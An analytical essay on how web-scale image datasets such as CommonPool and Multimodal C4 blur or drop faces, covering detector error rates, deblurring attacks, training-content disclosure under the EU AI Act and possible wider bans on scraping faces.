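To drop the blogger's beach photograph, the developer's program only has to detect that it contains a face, but the model then loses the beach and the caption too. Blurring keeps them, but the program has to locate her face and every other face in the picture exactly.

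### Blurring in CommonPool

Gadre and colleagues chose to blur faces in CommonPool. To save computing power, they shrank each picture to 224 by 224 pixels before running the SCRFD face detector. They kept every face box with a confidence score above 0.3. The download script blurs the area inside each box and softens the edges.

They checked the detector by looking at 3,293 random pictures themselves, not counting cartoon faces, and compared it with Rekognition, Amazon's commercial system. Precision is the share of flagged pictures that contain a face. Recall is the share of pictures with faces in which the detector found every clearly visible one.

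| | SCRFD | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |

Recall matters more than precision for privacy, because blurring a patch of wallpaper by mistake does little harm. SCRFD missed a clearly visible face in about one in eleven of the pictures that contained one, and Rekognition in about one in sixteen. Paying for Rekognition, the commercial detector, would therefore have reduced the number of pictures with a missed face by about a third.

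Gadre and colleagues also tested SCRFD on FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age. It found the central face in every picture. But a central face is much easier to find than a small one at the edge of a photograph, so the test does not rule out uneven performance across these groups on web pictures.

### What the audit found

Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random CommonPool pictures to look for faces that SCRFD had missed. Rekognition detected more faces than SCRFD in about 3,000 pictures, including 1,445 in which SCRFD had detected none. The researchers inspected those 1,445 by hand and found real human faces in 854, drawings or cartoons in 357, and no face in 234.

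The estimate for the whole dataset follows directly:

854 ÷ 100,000 = 0.854%

0.854% × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million pictures

Allowing for sampling error, Hong and colleagues give a range of 100 to 119 million. They call this a lower bound because it leaves out faces that both detectors missed. It also leaves out pictures in which SCRFD found only some of the faces. If SCRFD found the woman on the beach but not the child behind her, the script would blur only the woman, and the picture would not count towards the 109 million.

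The detector's test results suggest a higher total. SCRFD flagged about 25,000 of the 100,000 pictures. Its precision was 75.87 per cent, so about 19,000 of those contain real faces. At 90.53 per cent recall, it would have missed at least one clearly visible face in about 2,000 other pictures. That is 2 per cent of the sample, or roughly 250 million pictures across CommonPool. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies that counted faces differently.

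Most of the missed faces are small, with boxes of less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20. Shrinking the pictures probably made them harder to find, since a face 20 pixels wide in a 512-pixel picture becomes less than nine pixels wide. The CLIP models in DataComp also train on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so they can learn little from such a face, but a model trained at a higher resolution could learn more. Hong and colleagues also found many high-quality faces among those missed.

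The missed faces were darker on average than those SCRFD had found, and Rekognition's age estimates for them were lower. They could be darker because of poor lighting or darker skin, and the audit cannot separate the two.

Of the 854 pictures, 155 had a place in the picture or caption, and 52 had a name. A child under 13 was clearly visible in 48. At those rates, CommonPool would contain about 6.7 million pictures with a missed face and a name, and about 6.1 million with a young child's missed face. Some of the pictures with names are screenshots that show a profile photo next to the user's full name.

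The detector also missed faces in some of the most sensitive pictures. Of the 139 pictures that show a face and link a full name to a fact such as religion or sexual orientation, 20 had no face box, so the script would leave them unchanged.

All these figures assume that users leave the optional blurring switched on.

### Dropping pictures with faces

Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) dropped pictures instead. Their corpus, *Multimodal C4*, consists of web pages with pictures placed between the sentences, and developers use it to train models on mixed text and images. The full version has 571 million pictures. They checked a sample of 836 by hand and found recognisable faces in 28.3 per cent. They also made a "fewer faces" version with 375 million pictures.

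Running an accurate face detector on every picture would have cost too much, so they trained a much faster program to imitate one:

1. They ran a detector called RetinaFace on 60,000 pictures, kept only the answer to whether it had found a face, and discarded the coordinates.
2. Using four fifths of these pictures, they trained a simple classifier to predict RetinaFace's answer from a picture's CLIP embedding.
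3. On the remaining fifth, they chose a cut-off at which the classifier caught 95 per cent of the pictures in which RetinaFace had found a face.
4. They applied the classifier to the whole corpus and removed every picture it flagged.

The filter removed about a third of the pictures. That is somewhat more than the share with recognisable faces, so it probably discarded tens of millions of pictures that had no recognisable face. It also cut the number of web pages from 101 million to 78 million, which removed almost a quarter of the text.

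Zhu and colleagues then looked at 912 randomly chosen pictures that had passed the filters. Of these, 23 (2.5 per cent) arguably still showed a mostly unobscured human face. In twelve of the 23, the faces were tiny or blurred by movement, such as faces of three by four pixels in a distant crowd. One was a mural of Marilyn Monroe. Six showed a plausibly identifiable person, including two models in advertisements and a passer-by in the background of a city photograph.

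At those rates, the 375 million pictures would include about 9.5 million with a mostly unobscured face and 2.5 million with a plausibly identifiable person. The second estimate rests on only six pictures, so the true number could be from about 1 to 5 million. The 2.5 per cent rate for mostly unobscured faces is not directly comparable with the audit's lower rate of 0.85 per cent for CommonPool, so the difference does not show that dropping works worse than blurring. Zhu and colleagues looked at every picture in their sample, whereas Hong and colleagues looked only at those in which Rekognition had found a face and SCRFD had not.

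### What blurring leaves behind

Even when the detector finds a face, blurring may not hide whose it is. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) reported that neural networks trained on black-and-white faces blurred with YouTube's tool could pick the right person from 40 candidates more than half the time. Random guessing would have been right 2.5 per cent of the time.

The usual method, Gaussian blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. This spreads the information around without destroying it. Take two neighbouring pixels with brightness a = 100 and b = 200, and suppose the blur mixes them three to one:

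0.75a + 0.25b = 125

0.25a + 0.75b = 175

Anyone who knows the mixing weights can solve these two equations and recover 100 and 200. Pixelisation, which replaces a block with its average colour, would turn both pixels into 150, so nobody could tell whether the original values were, for example, 100 and 200 or 140 and 160.

Real software rounds its results, which makes a blur harder to undo. Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, found a way round this. If y is the blurred picture and G is the blurring program, they search for the picture x that would look most like y after blurring:

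minimise ‖y − G(x)‖

The researchers, who work at Meta, did not measure how often this reveals a person's identity, because they considered it unethical to try to identify real people. Instead, they tested whether a program could read restored images of handwritten digits, house numbers and licence plates. The table shows their results for house numbers and the accuracy of MetaCLIP, a CLIP-type model they trained on 2.1 billion image-text pairs after treating the faces in each way.

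| Treatment | Digits read after the attack | MetaCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% (no attack needed) | 64.83% |
| Gaussian blur | 84.2% | 64.35% |
| 16 blocks with added noise | 25.9% | 64.67% |
| One average colour | 19.6% | 64.83% |
| Black square | Nothing to restore | 64.38% |

A score of about 20 per cent is close to guessing, so the attack defeated the blur but not the coarser methods. The blur in the table has the same relative strength as that in a face-blurred version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Gadre and colleagues took CommonPool's blurring method from the same source.

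The attack assumes the attacker knows exactly how the blurring program works, which is realistic for CommonPool because its code is public. Faces may be harder to restore than digits, and saving a blurred picture as a compressed file loses more detail. An attacker usually would not need to restore the face, because CommonPool's table gives the web address of the original image. The weakness matters most when the original is no longer online. If the woman deletes her beach photograph, a blurred copy on someone's server may still contain enough information to reconstruct her face.

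Blurring also leaves the rest of the picture and its caption in place. A model can still learn to connect a footballer's name with his shirt and number. Mahloujifar and colleagues left this kind of clue out of their tests. Models trained on CommonPool with blurred faces could classify people by race and gender much better than chance. CommonPool's curators suspect that the models used clues outside the face or learned from faces the detector had missed.

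### What it costs in performance

Hiding faces has very little effect on the accuracy of models that classify pictures. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) compared many types of neural network trained on images with original, blurred or covered faces, and found that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Covering faces reduced accuracy slightly more than blurring them.

Gadre and colleagues got similar results with CLIP models. Blurring faces lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 28.7 to 28.2 per cent with one method of selecting the training data, and from 20.9 to 19.6 per cent with another. The average over all their tests fell by only 0.3 points in both cases.

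The differences between treatments in the MetaCLIP experiment are also small, and partly due to chance. For example, the model trained on blurred faces did 3.5 points better at recognising traffic signs, which the blurring is unlikely to explain. Filling each face with one average colour did at least as well as blurring on ImageNet and was much harder to reverse, so a developer training this kind of model has little reason to prefer blurring.

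These tests are weak evidence about faces themselves, because ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and objects. Performance drops more when the task involves people's bodies. Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained models to estimate people's poses, and the main score fell from 63.5 to 61.7 with blurring and to 61.0 with black squares.

Blurring is a greater risk for image generators, since a generator trained on blurred faces may learn to draw blurred faces. Gadre and colleagues warn of this when explaining their choice, which they made for a competition about recognition models. In *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis*, Berrada, Verbeek and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of blurring on OASIS, a program that turns a map of labelled regions, such as "person" or "road", into a realistic picture. They report FID, which measures how much the generated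 pictures differ from real ones (lower is better), and mIoU, which measures how well the pictures match the map (higher is better).

| Training pictures | FID, original → blurred | mIoU, original → blurred |
|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes) | 17.0 → 18.8 | 52.1 → 47.1 |
| ADE-20K (indoor and outdoor scenes) | 28.3 → 29.1 | 53.5 → 49.6 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 47.7 → 48.0 | 72.0 → 71.6 |

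The five-point drop in mIoU on everyday scenes is far larger than the drop for the classification models. In street scenes, where people are usually small, the effect almost disappears. The comparison is imperfect because Berrada and colleagues trained the models on blurred images themselves but took the scores for original images from the earlier OASIS paper. OASIS is also much smaller than a commercial image generator and doesn't generate images from text. The results support the view that blurring harms generators more than classifiers, but they aren't enough to estimate the harm precisely for a model like ChatGPT Images.

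A developer could avoid blurred output by replacing each real face with an invented one. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that how well this works depends on the quality of the model that generates the faces. They add that the method may be too slow for large datasets and could raise privacy problems if that model was trained on real people's faces.

### A map of where the faces are

Searching every picture for faces in order to blur them can leave a record of where the faces are, which makes it easier for someone else to collect them. This is true even if the detection produces no biometric data and a table of face coordinates is not a facial recognition database.

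CommonPool's curators had little choice about publishing such a record. They distribute addresses instead of pictures, so each user's script has to blur the faces and needs their locations to do it. The curators could have left the coordinates out and made every user run a face detector, but that would have been expensive, and some users would probably have skipped it. They could have deleted the coordinates if they had distributed blurred pictures, but then they would have been handing out copies of billions of other people's photographs.

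Dropping pictures avoids this dilemma. Zhu and colleagues needed to know only whether each picture contained a face, and they threw away the coordinates from their sample of 60,000. Anyone with both the full corpus and the "fewer faces" version can still compare them to find the pictures that the filter removed, most of which probably contain faces. Publishing both versions therefore also helps people find faces, though much less precisely than publishing coordinates would.

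Developers can just as easily use face detection to collect faces. *PaCo-FR* (2025), a paper on training models to analyse faces, reports that the makers of LAION-Face used a face detector to pick about 20 million images out of the web-scale LAION dataset. Because a developer can either keep or discard the images a detector flags, the important thing to disclose is which it did.

### What developers disclose

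The most detailed accounts of face filtering come from researchers who publish their datasets or experiments. Gadre et al. and Zhu et al. explain their detectors, thresholds and errors. Berrada et al., some of whom work at Meta, describe how they blurred faces to avoid training on identifiable personal data, but their work was a research project and does not show how Meta treats faces in the training data for its products.

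Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires companies that sell models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which it describes as a "common minimal baseline". Companies use the form to report the types and amount of data, its sources, which crawlers they used, how they respected copyright opt-outs and how they removed illegal content, but it has no field about faces.

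OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) shows that a developer can complete a disclosure form without mentioning faces. OpenAI reports that it used more than a billion images, including images of people, from public sources, partners and its own synthetic data. Its crawler collected images with their captions and alternative text. The company also uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information", but does not explain whether this means blurring faces or only removing details such as telephone numbers from text. It entered "N/A" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

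OpenAI clearly does not remove every picture of a person, though some of those it keeps may be licensed or synthetic. It could be blurring all, some or none of the faces. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* uses the same phrase about reducing personal information. Whether OpenAI blurs faces matters more for that model, because an image generator benefits from training on real ones.

In its *Model Training Notice*, Anthropic says it trains Claude on text, images and multimedia. Anthropic also explains how people can make a privacy request about personal data in its training material, including data from public websites. Neither statement shows whether Anthropic filters faces before training.

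Disclosure has improved since December 2025, when Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* said that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published no meaningful summaries for their new models. By late 2026, researchers had found 80 summaries and graded 64, according to AIAL's online tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*. They had also listed 46 models for which they could find no summary, though in their preliminary view each needs one. The table covers some of the main developers of models that read or generate images.

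| Developer | Example, with grades for transparency and usefulness | Models without a summary that AIAL could find |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: C+ and D+ | 4, including Sora 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: C+ and C | 14, including Veo 3.1 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1: C and D+ | 6, including Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Meta | Muse Image: C and D+ | None listed |
| Black Forest Labs | FLUX.3: B and C | 4, all versions of FLUX.2 |
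| Midjourney | Image and video models: D and D+ | None listed |

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, received the same grades as the summary for GPT-5.5. The grades do not measure what a company discloses about faces. The form has no field for faces, so a company may leave them out or mention them in a comment, whatever its grades.

As far as AIAL could find, the developers of 46 models have published no summary of their training data in the form the AI Act requires. These models include several that generate pictures or video, such as Sora 2, Veo 3.1, Imagen 4 Fast and FLUX.2, for which the treatment of faces matters most. The developers may have published some information elsewhere, as OpenAI and Google did in the model cards that Open Future criticised.

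## What the rules mean for the largest training pipelines

Suppose a developer with offices in the EU crawls 10 billion image-text pairs to train a multimodal model that describes, edits and generates pictures. If the crawl resembles CommonPool, a detector like SCRFD will flag faces in about 25 per cent of the pictures, or 2.5 billion. At the detector's measured precision, about 1.9 billion of these show real human faces, and the other 600 million are drawings or false alarms. The detector will also miss real faces in at least 85 million other pictures, perhaps 200 million.

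If the EU ban covers only facial recognition databases, as its current wording suggests, a developer training a multimodal model can keep nearly all of the pictures of faces it scrapes from the web, subject to the GDPR. If lawmakers extended the ban to any untargeted collection of facial images, the developer would have to drop those pictures, or blur or replace the faces in them.

### Staying outside a ban on recognition databases

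The most important precaution is to compute no face templates, which also saves computing time. But without them, the developer loses the most accurate way to limit how many pictures of each person the model is trained on, and cannot find someone's other pictures when they object to one.

Filtering by name is a partial substitute. At the rate Hong and colleagues found, about 88 million of the 10 billion pairs would mention one of some 48,000 celebrities. If the developer kept at most 25 pairs per name, it would remove about 87 million pairs, less than 1 per cent of the crawl. The model would then learn fewer faces, though the identity inference test sometimes works on people with fewer than 25 pictures. To handle objections, the EDPB suggests an opt-out list where people can identify themselves on particular websites before the crawl begins. The blogger could enter her blog's address, and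 the crawler would skip it without matching any faces, but it would still collect her friend's copy of the beach photograph.

The developer also needs embeddings of whole pictures to remove near-copies, but it can delete them afterwards. If one processor can embed 1,000 pictures a second, 100 processors could recompute the whole set in little more than a day. The main drawback of deletion is that staff can no longer search the data quickly, for example to check for a newly reported kind of illegal picture. A developer that keeps the embeddings can restrict searches to text queries, log every search and leave out cropped faces. These restrictions protect people less than deletion does, because anyone who can change the settings can search with a photograph.

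Captions that name people are harder to deal with. Hong and colleagues ran a name detector on 12.8 million image-caption pairs, and it flagged 1.3 million captions, many of them wrongly. At that rate, it would flag about a billion captions in the hypothetical crawl. The EDPB suggests replacing direct identifiers with placeholders during training, so that "Lionel Messi takes a free kick" becomes "[person] takes a free kick". Doing this to every flagged caption would also erase the names of places and paintings that the detector mistook for people.

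The developer could limit the damage by replacing names only where the picture contains a face. If names and faces occurred independently, about 250 million pairs would have both. The true number is probably higher, since people's names tend to accompany their pictures. The model would get worse at captioning press photographs and drawing politicians on request. Names would also remain inside some pictures, such as screenshots and scanned CVs. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that removing some personal information can lead a model to memorise what is left.

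Developers can discard Exif tags with very little effort. These tags, which cameras store in picture files, can include the owner's name and the place where the photograph was taken. CommonPool's download tool extracts them. At the rates the audit found, more than 20 million pictures in the hypothetical crawl would carry precise coordinates, which a model trained on pixels and captions doesn't need.

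After training, the developer can make the model refuse to name people from their faces and prevent it from sending faces to search services. The EDPB is particularly concerned about models with web search, which could identify people who meant to stay anonymous. Refusal makes the model less useful to a blind user who wants to know which colleague is in a picture, or to an archivist labelling old photographs. An exception for public figures would help the archivist, but the model would have to recognise a face to determine whether the exception applied. Refusal does not change how the training data is organised, so a developer that keeps a face index cannot rely on refusal to comply with the ban.

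Finally, a company that also sells face recognition should store the crawled data separately from that product's data, with separate access rights. Otherwise, an engineer could run the company's recognition network over the training set and create the database the law forbids. With this separation, the recognition team would have to collect its own face images, with consent. This may be the company's most expensive precaution, because recognition networks need many pictures of each person.

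### If the ban covered all untargeted collection of faces

If lawmakers rewrote Article 5(1)(e) to forbid AI systems from scraping facial images indiscriminately for any purpose, the ban would, on a strict reading, end general crawling for pictures, because a crawler usually cannot tell whether a picture contains a face until it has downloaded it. Developers could crawl only sources they knew to be free of faces, such as satellite images. A more workable version would let the crawler hold each picture briefly, run a face detector, and drop or blur any picture with a detected face before storing it.

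| Response | What the developer has left | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Drop every flagged picture | 7.5 billion pairs | Most scenes with people, and 600 million pictures without a real human face |
| Blur every flagged face | 10 billion pairs, 2.5 billion of them altered | Expressions, gaze and other facial detail |
| Drop flagged pictures and license others | 7.5 billion pairs plus the licensed pictures | Money, and much of the variety of ordinary photographs |

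A developer that dropped a quarter of its crawl could still finish with 10 billion pairs by collecting 13.3 billion. The main problem would be that the missing quarter would include most pictures of people cooking, playing the violin or performing surgery. A model trained without them would probably describe such activities less well and draw people badly.

Blurring faces keeps these scenes in the training data, but would probably harm image generators more than image classifiers. It could also harm video models, which need to learn how lips move in speech, and systems for sign languages, which use facial expressions as part of their grammar.

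Licensed pictures would fall outside the ban because nobody scraped them. At a hypothetical price of 10 cents each, replacing all 1.9 billion pictures of real faces would cost €190 million, and at €1 each, €1.9 billion. A developer would probably buy far fewer, perhaps 20 million portraits to train a generator on faces. A photographer's licence covers the copyright but does not establish that the person in the picture agreed. The developer would therefore need pictures with signed releases, which are more common for professional models than for passers-by.

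A developer that dropped every flagged picture would still keep the 85 million or more that the detector missed. Checking the remaining 7.5 billion pictures by hand, at five seconds each, would take about 5,800 working years. A ban that tolerated no misses would therefore be impossible to obey at this scale.

### Who could adapt most easily

A ban on scraping would do least harm to companies that already hold their users' photographs. Meta, for example, does not need to scrape Facebook to train on pictures people post there. Unless lawmakers also restricted training on uploads, such companies would keep a large supply of real faces that their competitors could no longer collect. They would still need a legal basis under the GDPR and would still have to keep their promises to users.

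A small developer without its own platform would have to buy pictures or train without images of faces. It could not avoid this by using an existing dataset such as CommonPool, because anyone who uses CommonPool has to download the pictures from the web again. The EDPB also treats a developer that trains on someone else's scraped data as responsible, in principle, for its own processing.

Curators of open datasets could publish tables that omit every picture with a detected face, much as Zhu and colleagues did with *Multimodal C4*. But they usually cannot afford to license portraits and give them away. If open datasets with faces disappeared, outsiders could no longer audit them. Hong and colleagues could count CommonPool's unblurred faces only because its curators had published it, while the largest companies keep their datasets closed. The researchers acknowledge that audits like theirs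 might make developers more secretive, but point out that developers were already secretive.

### Arguments for and against a wider ban

Hong and colleagues make the most developed case for stricter limits on collecting personal data in general, not only faces. One of their reasons is that a single dataset can be used to train thousands of models, so regulating the dataset may be more effective than correcting each model separately.

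They also draw on the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, who argue that the law should protect obscurity. A photograph on a little-read blog is public, but few people will ever find it. A scraper that gathers billions of such photographs in one place removes that protection, even if it computes no templates. In terms similar to Recital 43 of the AI Act, the EDPB warns that large-scale, indiscriminate collection can create a sense of surveillance. It adds that people may censor themselves as a result.

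This argument is strongest for a dataset that anyone can search and weaker for a private training set, because the photograph on the blog remains about as hard to find as before. The danger then comes from the model, which might name the woman or generate pictures of her. Rules on captions and outputs address that danger more directly than a ban on collecting images of her face.

Opponents can argue that heavy duties favour the largest companies. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made this case on Techdirt in June 2026 against a Californian copyright bill that would make developers list the registered works they train on. He argues that much of this information does not exist, and that the bill would entrench the biggest AI companies. A ban on scraping faces would be easier to obey than that bill, because a program can find most faces, whereas no machine-readable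 list of copyrighted works exists. But the ban might give large companies a greater advantage, since some of them own huge collections of users' photographs.

Privacy World's objection to the EDPB's draft guidelines would also apply to a wider ban that punished developers for every face their detectors missed. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring reasonable safeguards, as they did in the 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes.

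Enforcement is another reason for doubt. Köver (2026), in *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt*, reports that the face search engine PimEyes has kept operating despite the existing ban, that Germany's Bundesnetzagentur is saying little about it, and that the federal government is trying to get around the ban. If authorities do not act against a company that sells face searches, a wider ban might mainly burden developers that try to comply.

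Policy is also moving towards looser rules for training, as the Digital Omnibus proposals show. Requiring developers to blur faces by default, with an exception for those who can show that their image generators need unblurred faces, would be a more modest step than a wider ban. It would protect most people in the pictures and have little effect on models that only classify or describe images.

### Where the training takes place

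China already treats training separately from the use of face recognition. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025), issued jointly with the Ministry of Public Security, took effect on 1 June 2025. Article 2 exempts the use of facial recognition technology in mainland China for research and development or "algorithm training". According to Digital Policy Alert's *China*, the regulator confirmed in its guidance that the Measures are meant to leave room for research and development.

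This exemption is only from the Measures. *China's Face Recognition Regulation*, an article on the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, points out that developers must still comply with China's general personal information law. The translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology therefore go too far with the word "unrestricted" when they call the exemption a loophole that allows apparently unrestricted use of the technology for training.

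The exemption also matters less for ordinary multimodal training, which probably falls outside the Measures anyway. The Measures define facial recognition technology as technology that uses facial information to distinguish an individual's identity. A developer that trains on pictures and captions without computing templates probably does not use such technology.

The exemption is more valuable to a developer that computes face templates to limit the number of pictures per person. Without it, the developer would have to register with a provincial regulator within 30 working days of holding facial information on 100,000 people. It would also generally have to keep that information on the device that recorded it unless each person consented separately. A web crawl cannot meet that requirement. The exemption no longer helps once a company uses the trained system to identify people in China.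 Baker McKenzie's *China*, a law firm's summary, lists verification and identification as the two uses the Measures typically cover.

A face index built in China to balance training data could be exempt there, but in the EU the same index would have to rely on a disputed exclusion in the European Commission's guidelines. Moving the crawl outside the EU may also avoid the EU ban, even if the developer offers the finished model in the EU. Recital 106 of the AI Act expects developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU to follow EU copyright rules wherever they train, but the act has no equivalent statement about faces.

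A wider ban with the same structure as the present one would leave a larger gap. A company could collect faces in California or Shenzhen and sell the model in Paris, while a French competitor could not collect them at home. Lawmakers could close the gap by making compliance a condition of offering the model in the EU. Regulators would then have to find out what data a foreign developer had used for training.

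### The public summary of training content

Under Article 53(1)(d), every provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market must publish a summary of its training content, including providers outside the EU and those that release open-source models. This transparency duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

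The summary for the hypothetical crawl would contain little about its 2.5 billion pictures with faces. In the European Commission's template, the developer would tick "more than 1 billion images", as would the developer of a crawl a fifth of the size. Developers report the size after filtering, but one that had removed every face would still tick the same box as one that had kept them all.

The developer must also list the top 10 per cent of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. If it crawled 4 million domains, the list would have 400,000 entries. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The blogger would learn little from the list. If her blog has its own domain, it is probably too small to appear. If a large blogging service hosts it, the list may show only the service's main domain, which does not reveal whether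 the crawler visited her page. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers answer questions about unlisted domains.

The section on user data is more informative. A provider must say whether it trained on data from its other products, describe those products, and say whether the data included images. So people can learn that a social network trains on its users' pictures, though not how many show faces. This disclosure would be especially useful under a wider ban on scraping, which would make such pictures more valuable.

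A wider ban might also require providers to reveal more in the summary, even if the form stayed the same. Providers must describe there, in general terms, how they remove illegal content from their training data. If scraped faces counted as illegal content, a provider would have to mention its face filter. It could object that the ban covered only the collection of the pictures and did not make the pictures themselves illegal.

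Even a complete form omits much of what matters for faces. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that transparency mandates don't reveal the practices, standards and reasons behind AI systems. Two developers could crawl the same pictures and publish identical summaries, even if only one had built a searchable index of every face.
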